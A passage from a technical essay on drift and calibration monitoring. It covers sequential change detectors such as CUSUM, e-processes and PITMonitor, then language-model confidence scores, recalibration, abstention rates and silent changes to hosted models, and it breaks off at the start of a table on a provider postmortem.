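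Franck and colleagues advise finding the cause of an alarm before recalibrating, and Swaminathan and colleagues advise the same for hospital models. In this example, recalibrating again might have restored average calibration while the network still could not recognise a plane.

For independent outcomes, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case detection delay for a given average run length, provided the change matches the chosen alternative. But *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) shows that CUSUM can fail on models that update themselves. If the model adapts quickly after a change, its errors shrink before the sum reaches the limit, and the change goes unreported. A deployer could also run the chart on a frozen copy of the model, which would keep making the errors.

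### Evidence that allows stopping at any time

A CUSUM chart with a constant false-alarm rate will eventually give a false alarm, however low that rate is. An *e-process*, a running measure of evidence, instead limits the chance of ever giving one, no matter how often the analyst checks it or when monitoring stops.

*PACE* (2026) uses the idea to decide whether a revised AI agent is better than the old one, and explains it as a betting game. The analyst starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. If that hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so expected wealth never exceeds 1. The chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, because if it were higher, the analyst could make an average profit by stopping at 20. Raising the alarm when wealth reaches $1/\alpha$ therefore limits the chance of ever having a false alarm to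 $\alpha$, a result known as Ville's inequality.

The likelihood ratio behind the CUSUM chart is a fair bet of this kind. For the borrower with a PD of 10%, a default multiplies wealth by 1.82 and repayment multiplies it by 0.909. If the PD is right, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.82 + 0.9 × 0.909 = 1. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) sketches a monitor for deployed classifiers that multiplies such ratios together. The CUSUM chart uses the same ratios but resets wealth to 1 whenever it would fall below 1, so it detects a late change sooner but loses the lifetime guarantee.

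The guarantee also reduces power. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) gives an example with 100 observations in which an ordinary test detects an effect 91% of the time and a standard sequential test detects it 79% of the time, even though the sequential test is set up using the true effect size.

*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that multiplying the evidence is generally no longer valid if the analyst makes new forecasts before learning the results of earlier ones. Valid alternatives exist, but they can have much less power. This matters for one-year PDs because a lender that issues loans every month always has twelve batches waiting for their outcomes, and one recession can affect them all.

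### PITMonitor

PITMonitor, the method in *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026), uses an e-process to detect changes in calibration without choosing an alternative hypothesis in advance. It works in five steps.

1. It finds where each outcome falls in the model's predicted distribution. If the model predicts a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, an outcome of 110 is at the 84th percentile, or 0.84. This number is the probability integral transform (PIT). For a calibrated model, PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
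2. It ranks each new PIT among all those so far and divides by their number, with a little random noise to make the result continuous. As long as the distribution of PITs is stable, the resulting values are spread evenly, whether or not the model is calibrated.
3. It sorts these values into a histogram, by default with 100 bins, and bets that the next one will fall where earlier ones were common. If a bin has held 2% of the values instead of the expected 1%, landing in it doubles the wealth. A bin that has held 0.5% halves it.
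4. It spreads its starting wealth over every possible date of change, because nobody knows when a change will come. Bets that start at observation $t$ get a share of $1/(t(t+1))$. If $e_t$ is the latest payoff, total wealth is $M_t = e_t\,(M_{t-1} + 1/(t(t+1)))$, and the alarm goes off when it reaches $1/\alpha$.
5. After an alarm, it estimates when the change began. It tries every possible date and chooses the one after which the values are most clearly uneven.

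PITMonitor detects changes in calibration, not poor calibration itself. If a model's probabilities have always been double what they should be, the alarm should not go off. A CUSUM chart can also detect a model that was wrong from the beginning, but a deployer using PITMonitor needs to check calibration separately at the start.

### Comparison with other detectors

Farran tested PITMonitor on artificial data, using a neural network that predicts a number together with its uncertainty. Each of the 10,000 test streams had 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. The change was abrupt, was gradual, or began in a small region of the inputs and spread in three stages. Farran compared PITMonitor against all seven detectors in river, a software library for streaming data, at their default settings.

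| Detector | False alarm before the change | Detected: abrupt, gradual, spreading | Average delay: abrupt, gradual, spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, 96.2%, 96.2% | 77, 189, 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 99.1%, 99.1% | 27, 27, 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0%, 94.0%, 52.5% | 60, 168, 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 90.0%, 22.0% | 405, 666, 2,050 |

The other four detectors gave a false alarm in more than 90% of the streams. Each run stopped at the first alarm, so a detector that gave a false alarm had no chance to detect the real change. PITMonitor gave a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in the other 96.2%. ADWIN, which uses an adaptive window like the one in Davis's hospital system, also detected the change in every stream where it had not given a false alarm.

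ADWIN was faster in all three scenarios and gave fewer false alarms. But PITMonitor guarantees that the chance of even one false alarm stays below 5%, no matter how long monitoring continues. ADWIN's chance would pass 5% after about 14,000 stable observations if its false alarms continued at the same pace. On this evidence, ADWIN looks like the better choice for a deployer with a few thousand outcomes.

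The results for the worst detectors depend heavily on their settings. One of them, Page-Hinkley, gave a false alarm in 99.6% of the streams. Franck and colleagues point out that Page-Hinkley is mathematically a CUSUM chart. A limit suited to the data would have prevented most of those false alarms.

PITMonitor's estimate of when a change occurred was off by an average of 1.2 observations for abrupt changes, 6.8 for gradual ones and 1,839 for spreading ones. The method assumes a single change, and when there are several stages it tends to locate the strongest instead of the first.

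Farran lists further limits of PITMonitor. It responds slowly during roughly the first 100 observations, before the histogram has much data. It can also be slow after a long stable period, because old values dominate the histogram. As PITs from after the change join the group that later ones are ranked against, the signal fades, so a late change may never cause an alarm. Resetting the histogram periodically may help. But each restart of the whole monitor brings another 5% chance of a false alarm, and ten restarts bring the total chance to about 40%.

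An alarm can also mean that calibration has improved, so someone has to compare the PITs from before and after the change. Seasonal patterns could invalidate the guarantee, which assumes that PITs are independent and have a stable distribution when nothing is wrong. Farran's test data had no seasonal patterns, and the outcome was continuous. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, the analyst would have to add random noise to get a continuous PIT, which makes each outcome less informative.

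*Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduces the delay for monitors of this type by lowering the threshold. A threshold of $1/\alpha$ has to work for every possible e-process, so it is often higher than necessary. With 99 runs of data known to be stable, an analyst can record the highest wealth in each run and use the fifth-highest peak as the threshold. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, but only for a period fixed in advance.

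### An alarm for AUC

A single outcome can update a calibration alarm, but an AUC alarm needs cases both with and without the event, so evidence builds up slowly when events are rare. *powerROC* (2025) calculates that a hospital would need 450 patients, 90 of whom die, to estimate one mortality model's AUC with a 95% interval 0.1 wide. A fall of 0.03 in AUC would be hard to detect in a sample of that size.

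The mathematics is also harder for AUC because it compares pairs of cases. Cai, Hu and Li (2026), in *Asymptotic Anytime-Valid Inference for U-statistics*, study statistics that average over pairs of observations. Each new observation forms pairs with earlier ones, so the statistic is not a sum of independent steps, and the usual sequential methods do not apply directly. In large samples, however, the statistic usually behaves almost like an ordinary average, with one contribution from each observation. Cai and colleagues use this to construct intervals that stay valid under continuous monitoring.

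These formulas do not cover AUC, which compares two groups, but a similar approach seems possible. One of them gives an interval 43% wider than an ordinary 95% interval when monitoring starts, and 62% wider when there are ten times as many observations. The three-band lender's AUC has a standard error of 0.017 after a year, so its margin would grow from 0.033 to at least 0.048. The intervals also assume that the true value stays constant, so earlier data would dilute a recent fall.

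The simpler method is to measure ranking quality in batches. *Prequential AUC*, which *Contextual One-Class Classification in Data Streams* (2019) credits to Brzezinski and Stefanowski, measures AUC over a sliding window of recent cases. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) applies a CUSUM chart to batches of 1,000 images, though it tracks sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) instead of AUC. *TWIN* (2025) points to sequential detectors based on Wilcoxon-type statistics, the family that includes AUC. Larger batches make each AUC estimate more precise but less frequent.

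Xu monitors the calibration slope instead of AUC, using only *which* loans defaulted and not how many. Suppose two borrowers have PDs of 10% and 1%, and exactly one defaults. The chance that it is the riskier borrower is 92% if the slope is 1, 77% if it is 0.5, and 50% if it is 0. Doubling both borrowers' odds changes none of these figures. Xu extends the calculation to all the loans in a month and multiplies the monthly evidence into an e-process. A recession that raises everyone's odds by the same factor therefore doesn't cause false alarms, unlike in most tests of calibration.

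Xu tested this on 1.3 million US mortgages, where the event is early repayment. AUC moved from month to month, but chance and the changing mix of loans explained most of the movement. With the slope held constant, simulated outcomes reproduced an estimated 78% of the variance in monthly AUC for 2004–2015 (uncertainty range 57% to 100%) and 70% for 2016–2025 (48% to 100%).

An AUC chart with the usual industry thresholds gave a false alarm in nearly every 144-month simulation. Xu then set every alarm's threshold to allow about 5% false alarms and simulated a lender with 4,000 loans and a model whose slope fell from 1 to 0.55 over a year. The AUC chart went off after the change in only 4% of runs, no more often than by chance. A version of the slope alarm detected the fall in 99% of runs, but with a median delay of 45 months. A separate alarm for the overall level of risk was much quicker,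 with a median delay of 12 months when the odds of early repayment gradually rose by a factor of 1.8, and 7 months when they rose by a factor of 3.3.

Part of the 45-month delay comes from the alarm's tolerance, since Xu designed it to ignore any slope above 0.646. The slope alarm also never went off when Xu shuffled the scores of a fifth of the loans, which should worsen the ranking enough to lower the Gini by about a fifth. A stricter tolerance would detect smaller losses but cause more alarms about changes that may not matter.

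Larger portfolios shorten the wait. In another simulation, where the true slope was 0.90, Xu measured how long it took to establish that the slope was below 1. The median was 26 months with 2,000 loans, 13 with 5,000, 4 with 20,000 and 2 with 50,000.

The slope can also change when the ranking does not. When Xu doubled the log-odds of every prediction partway through a run, the slope halved and a slope alarm went off the same month. Slope alarms are therefore easiest to interpret when the model stays fixed. After retraining, the deployer needs a new reference slope before treating an alarm as a sign of worse ranking.

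## Confidence scores from general-purpose language models

A credit scorecard outputs the probability that a borrower will default, and the lender can later check whether the borrower did. A language model outputs text, so deployers have to decide which number to treat as the model's probability and what counts as the event before they can monitor its ranking quality or calibration. Usually the event is that an answer is correct, and researchers call the probability the model's confidence.

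### Three sources of confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1. On a multiple-choice question, an analyst can use the probability of the letter the model chose. For a longer answer, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Long answers get low products whether or not they are right, so many studies use the geometric mean, which is 0.71 in this example. Both figures measure how likely the model was to write those exact words. If "Einstein" and "Albert Einstein" each have a probability of 45%, the model was 90% likely to name Einstein, but neither answer's score reflects this.

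The analyst can also ask the model to state a probability. This works with any model, including commercial ones whose providers don't reveal token probabilities. But *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that stated confidence is sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Stated confidence also conflates whether the model has any internal signal that it is uncertain with whether it expresses that signal accurately in words.

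The third source is agreement among repeated answers. The analyst asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the sampling, and if seven answers match, the confidence is 0.7. This takes ten model calls instead of one, and a model that repeats the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 1.

### Ranking and calibration of answers

For a language model's confidence scores, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and calibration compares confidence with the share of answers that are correct. Accuracy corresponds to the default rate. A model can therefore become more accurate while its AUC falls, if its confidence scores are less useful for distinguishing the remaining mistakes from correct answers.

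Calibration and ranking quality can also fail separately in language models' confidence scores. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero but cannot rank its answers, like a lender that gives every borrower the same probability of default. A law firm with time to check a tenth of a model's answers needs only the ranking to choose which ones to check, although *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* describes AUC, which measures ranking, as less useful for deployment.

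### What post-training does to probabilities

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If token A comes next 70% of the time and token B 30%, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%, so this stage rewards calibration.

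Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. It often includes preference training, in which people or other models compare answers and the model is trained to make the preferred kind more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the probability GPT-4 gave each answer letter with how often that letter was correct, on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. ECE was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after.

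One reason is that preference training rewards good answers instead of accurate probabilities. Suppose that on some kind of question A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, and each right answer earns a reward of 1. Always answering A earns 0.70 on average, while answering A only 70% of the time earns 0.58, so training pushes the probability of A towards 100%. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a strength $\beta$. The best new odds of answering A are then

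$$\text{odds}_{\text{new}} = \text{odds}_{\text{old}} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the average rewards. With $\beta$ = 0.2, the odds rise from 2.33 to 17.2, which is a probability of 94.5%. A is still right only 70% of the time.

In this example the ranking stays the same, because questions with a higher original probability also have a higher new one. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that in several model families, confidence separated right from wrong answers well, but ECE was high because the probabilities had become too extreme. Real preferences also depend on tone, length and the raters' mistakes, so they could make the ranking worse too.

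Extreme probabilities can cause ties between confidence scores. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o Mini returned a probability of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. Recalibrating those scores cannot separate a model's wrong answers from its right ones, because the scores are identical.

Later work found that the damage to calibration varies. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.218 for one post-trained model, three times GPT-4's. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found no consistent change in calibration after fine-tuning in models that handle both images and text. A new generation of models can also be much better calibrated than the last. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that 93% of GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions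 were right when it gave them an average probability of 0.96, compared with only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability.

### Hard questions, easy questions and newer models

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study, with an analysis plan registered in advance, that asked 11 models to state their confidence in their answers to six sets of questions. Their average confidence was 88%, but 79% of the answers were correct. The models were overconfident on law-school logic problems, where 58.6% of their answers were correct, and mostly underconfident on easy science and reading questions.

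Those question sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built a test called LifeEval. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, estimates the age at death, and gives the chance that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the actual chance. On the hardest questions, with a one-year margin, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual chance was 9.6%.

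| Model | Average chance of being right | Average confidence | ECE | Effect of difficulty on overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

A value near 1 in the last column means that confidence hardly responds to difficulty. The four models' guesses were about equally good, but their ECE differed by a factor of ten. The five reasoning models in the study, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six. All eleven models are now more than a year old, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

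If a model is underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, a change in the mix of questions can upset its calibration even though the model stays the same. Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones, and its average confidence is 85% on easy questions and 75% on hard ones. If half the questions are hard, average confidence and accuracy are both 80%. If the hard share rises to 80%, accuracy falls to 71% but average confidence falls only to 77%.

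ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 newer models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question three times. They ranged from calculations to questions nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The main measure was the Brier score of the stated confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from random guessing with 25% confidence.

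ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also depends on ranking and accuracy. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105 with only 70.5% of answers correct, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% right. The scaled Brier score, which allows for accuracy, is about 0.50 for the volunteer and 0.28 for Gemini. The volunteer's confidence therefore said much more about which answers were right, though this is one person on one test.

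GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. But Flash-Lite belongs to Google's smallest and cheapest class of models, so its size may explain this better than its version.

### The same model, asked differently

The best way to ask for confidence depends on whether the deployer needs calibration or ranking quality. *REHEARSE* (2025) measures calibration by ECE and ranking quality by AUC for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. With plain prompting, ECE was 0.199 and AUC was 0.650 on trivia questions, but ECE was 0.570 and AUC was 0.507 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On MMLU-Pro, a prompting method called Top-K raised AUC to 0.600 but left ECE at 0.527. Another method, Self-Cal, cut ECE to 0.373 but raised AUC only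 to 0.538. The prompts also changed some of the answers, which may account for part of each difference.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, removed this complication. They collected answers from five open models on four sets of questions (20 combinations) and kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed. They then measured the token probability of the same answer after different prompts, including the bare question and the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct.

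| Confidence measure | Average ECE | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The two token measures have almost the same ECE but opposite errors. Average confidence was 14.9% after the bare question, which was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations, and 73.2% after the original prompt, which was too high in all 20. AUC was 0.189 higher after the original prompt, so the order of the answers changed as well. Stated confidence has a higher AUC than token probability after the bare question, but a lower AUC than token probability after the original prompt.

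Most of this change came from the instruction. Prompting only for a short answer, without mentioning confidence, raised the AUC of token probability to about 0.72. Kim and Kang found a similar shift in four larger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. A deployer that rewrites its prompt should therefore expect both measures to change, and needs a new baseline before attributing a change to the model.

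Kim and Kang also gave the models ready-made answers and asked only how confident they were in them. The models barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and tended to favour their own wrong answers. Stated confidence may partly reflect how hard a question looks. A score based on apparent difficulty could still produce an AUC of 0.7 across many questions, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

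It also matters whether the model is asked for its confidence before or after it reasons. Confidence stated beforehand can only describe the model's chance of solving the problem, whereas confidence stated afterwards can take its answer into account. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to give both. The earlier score could help a deployer send hard questions to a stronger model without first generating an answer.

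### Whether recalibration survives a new task

Temperature scaling, the standard correction for token probabilities, divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax. With two possible answers, this divides the log-odds by $T$, so $1/T$ is a calibration slope with the intercept fixed at 0. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) fitted $T$ = 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B on 40,000 two-option questions about latitude. This gives a slope of 0.30 and lowers a raw confidence of 99% to 80%.

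Recalibration can greatly reduce calibration error on the task used for fitting. *Your Pre-trained LLM* reports that temperature scaling with known answers cut ECE from 0.218 to 0.041. *Rational Tuning* reports an average ECE below 0.05 on most benchmarks with a different recalibration method. The worst average was 0.074, on medical questions.

*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) treats temperature scaling as preserving the ranking of cases. That is true when questions have two options, but not always when they have more. Suppose a model gives the four options of one question probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and the options of another 60%, 40%, 0% and 0%. With $T$ = 2, the top probabilities become 47% and 55%, so the second question now ranks above the first. Because such changes can affect AUC, a deployer should recalculate it after temperature scaling on multiple-choice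 questions.

Recalibration tends to work less well when the task changes. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), it only partly corrected a preference-trained model's overconfidence on questions outside the domain used for fitting. *CALIBER* also found transfer to other question sets difficult. *Confidence over Time* (2026) looks for patterns in how confidence rises and falls during reasoning. Patterns learned on other tasks worked clearly worse than patterns learned on the task being tested.

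A calibration method can make confidence scores worse when the data changes. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests methods that learn confidence from whether repeated answers agree. One of them, which starts from token probabilities, had good ECE on familiar data but did worse than raw token probabilities when it was moved between two sets of maths problems. Another version, with a learned first stage, transferred better, with an ECE of 0.08 when the language of the problems changed, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities.

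A difference in difficulty between tasks is enough to cause such failures. Suppose answers with a raw confidence of 99% are right 80% of the time on one task and 95% of the time on another. The first task needs a temperature of about 3.3 and the second about 1.6. If the deployer uses 3.3 for both, the second task's answers will get a confidence of 80% even though they are right 95% of the time. These experiments switch between whole question sets, which is probably a larger change than most deployers see from month to month. They are therefore better evidence for fitting a separate temperature to each task than for how quickly a fitted temperature goes out of date.

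*Your Pre-trained LLM* describes a way to recalibrate a model on a new task without known answers. The method sets the temperature so that the post-trained model's confidence matches that of its pre-trained version, using only questions on which both give the same answer. Customers of a commercial model usually can't do this because they have no access to the pre-trained version.

### Models that decline to answer

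A deployed model can also say it doesn't know, and models differ greatly in when they do so. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a company that compares AI models, asks factual questions and allows this reply. The company's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't give a correct answer:

$$\text{guess rate}=\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partly correct}+\text{not attempted}}$$

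At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for the later Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. The published accuracies, net scores and guess rates imply these approximate shares of all questions:

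| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |

The guess rate uses no confidence scores and depends on how sure a model has to be before it answers, so it differs from both AUC and ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 90% confidence on 500 questions and 20% on another 500. If it answers everything, it gets 550 right and 450 wrong, for a guess rate of 100%. If it declines the second group, it gets 450 right and 50 wrong, for a guess rate of 9%. If an analyst asked for a best guess and a confidence on every question, AUC would be 0.854 and ECE would be 0 in both cases. A model that declined every question would have a guess rate of 0%, however bad its confidence scores were.

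GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% could therefore mean that it is overconfident, or that it answers even when its confidence is low. To tell which, a deployer would have to collect a confidence score for every question, including those the model would normally decline.

The right cut-off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the benefit of a correct one. Artificial Analysis's net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, so a model scores highest if it answers whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. In the example, the model would score 10 by answering everything and 40 by declining the harder half. If only correct answers counted, answering everything would score higher, 55% to 45%, and Artificial Analysis (2025) says this kind of grading encourages models to guess. Compared with Argon, Carbon gives about four extra correct answers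 for each extra wrong one, which is an improvement unless the harm of a wrong answer is more than about four times the benefit of a correct one.

The guess rate can change sharply between versions of a model. GPT-6 Astra's was 51% when Artificial Analysis (2026) first tested it in September, down from 92% for its predecessor. On the updated test, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50% and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 59%. The rate can also change between versions of the test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon's rate at 15% on the earlier version, and it dropped to 4% on the updated one. The update removed "saturated" questions, but that probably didn't cause the drop. If nearly every model answered those questions correctly, removing them should hardly affect a rate that leaves out correct answers.

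Refusals and unreadable replies also complicate AUC and ECE. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) counts every response towards accuracy but excludes those without a valid confidence from AUC and ECE. This can make a model look better than it is if it fails to give a confidence mainly on hard questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead assign such replies a random answer with 25% confidence. But random answers to four-option questions are right 25% of the time, so a model that refused every question would look almost perfectly calibrated. It seems safer to report the share of missing confidences alongside both measures.

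### Deciding whether free text is correct

Unlike multiple-choice answers, free-form answers need a grader to decide whether they are right. Kim and Kang's default rule accepts an answer if it matches the reference or if either text contains the other. Such a rule would wrongly accept "Paris, Texas" when the reference is "Paris". Exact matching would avoid that error but reject the correct answer "the city of Paris". Kim and Kang found that the choice of rule could change whether stated confidence or token probability looked better.

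A grader's mistakes can make a model look worse calibrated and worse at ranking than it is. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence and on 20% of those it gives with 20% confidence, with equal numbers of each, so its AUC is 0.80. If the grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the observed rates become 78% and 27%, which makes the confidence look too extreme, and AUC drops to 0.76. A deployer that changes its grader could mistake these shifts for drift in the model, so it should first regrade a sample of old answers with the new grader.

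Some grading methods don't produce an event that can be compared with a confidence score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes tests in which a language model judges correctness, and others in which software checks the final state of a database. Either can supply a yes-or-no outcome. But in its test of videos made with code, a model compares entries in pairs, which shows which video is better but not whether either is good enough. Confidence in being "correct" can't be checked against that result unless the deployer sets a standard.

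Even yes-or-no grading can use different definitions of success. One of the company's data-analysis tests counts a task as solved only if all five attempts succeed. If a model succeeds 80% of the time and the attempts are independent, all five succeed only 33% of the time, so a stated confidence of 80% would be right for a single attempt but far too high for this test.

Long answers raise the same problem. If a report contains ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 35%. A single confidence of 90% could be correct for the average claim but far too high for the whole report. The deployer has to tell the model whether to estimate the chance that an average claim is true or the chance that every claim is true, and then grade its confidence on the same basis.

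A model acting as an agent may search files, run programs and correct its own errors before it finishes a task. Multiplying its confidences for the separate steps would be misleading, because one early mistake can ruin all the later steps, while another may be repaired along the way. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) cites research that found agents overconfident and concluded that calibration has to cover the whole course of a task. It also cites a report in which early uncertainty helped predict the outcome only when the task was nearly complete.

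If that finding holds more widely, confidence would be least informative early on, when stopping a failing task would save the most. A deployer that records confidence during long tasks should compare scores from the same stage, such as the halfway point or just before the agent submits its work. Otherwise AUC could fall simply because more of the scores come from early steps.

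## Hosted models that change without the deployer's action

A bank's scorecard gives the same points for the same characteristics until the bank changes it, so if its predictions get worse, the cause is usually a change in the borrowers, the data or the economy. A deployer that uses GPT or Claude through an application programming interface (API) can't assume this, because the model runs on the provider's computers. Between two identical requests a week apart, the provider may have replaced the model, edited the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), updated the software that runs the model, or adjusted its safety filters, all under the same product name.

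### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. One task was to work out step by step whether a number such as 17,077 is prime. In the first version of the paper, from July 2023, GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had got worse.

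Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They gave the same models 500 composite numbers, leaving out any with a factor below 30 so that the models couldn't take shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", whatever the number was. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were guessing and that only the preferred guess had changed.

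In the October 2023 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues tested the models on 500 primes and 500 randomly chosen composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. In June, GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite (the paper misprints this total as 99.7%).

### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, distinguishes sensitivity from response bias. Sensitivity is how well the answers separate the two classes, which corresponds to ranking quality. In medicine, the same word means the share of ill patients that a test catches. Response bias is a tendency to favour one answer, which corresponds to the position of a cut-off. If a test asks whether numbers are prime but includes only primes, a perfect model and one that always answers "prime" get the same score.

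| | Primes called prime | Composites called prime | Accuracy on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Always "prime" | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | about 30% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 0.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 7.4% | about 8% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | about 34% | 76.2% |

The July 2023 test measured only the first column. The approximate figures assume that each model recognised the same share of primes in both versions of the paper. The published breakdown confirms this for GPT-4 in June.

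If $H$ is the share of primes called prime, $F$ is the share of composites called prime, and $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, the usual measures of sensitivity ($d'$) and response bias ($c$) are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A $d'$ of 0 means guessing, and a positive $c$ means a bias against answering "prime". For GPT-4, $c$ went from −0.7 to 2.4, but $d'$ also fell, from 2.5 to about 0.9. If only the bias had changed, the June version would have recognised about 36% of the primes instead of 2.4%. The June $d'$ is a rough estimate, because it depends on a single composite that the model called prime.

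Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the first test couldn't measure ability, but their claim that all four versions were equally bad depends on their choice of composites. About 95% of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 have a factor below 30, and the March version of GPT-4 seems to have recognised many of these. It had some ability to tell primes from composites, and the June version had much less under the same prompt.

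The likely reason is that the June version ignored the instruction to think step by step. Its average answer shrank from 821 characters to 4. On another task, counting "happy numbers" (numbers that reach 1 if you keep adding up the squares of their digits), Chen and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step work raised GPT-4's accuracy by 56.6 percentage points in March but only 3.2 in June. Without that request, accuracy was slightly higher in June. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between a model's capabilities, which they expect to stay much the same, and its behaviour, which providers often adjust. A change in either can stop a deployer's prompt from working, but if only the behaviour has changed, a new prompt may fix the problem.

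The coding results show the same problem with measurement. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10% between March and June, because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. After Chen and colleagues removed these marks, the share was 52% in March and 70% in June. The programs had improved, but any deployer that ran them automatically would have seen most of them fail.

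### Three faults in August 2025

A provider can also degrade a model by accident. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Start, and first fixes | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
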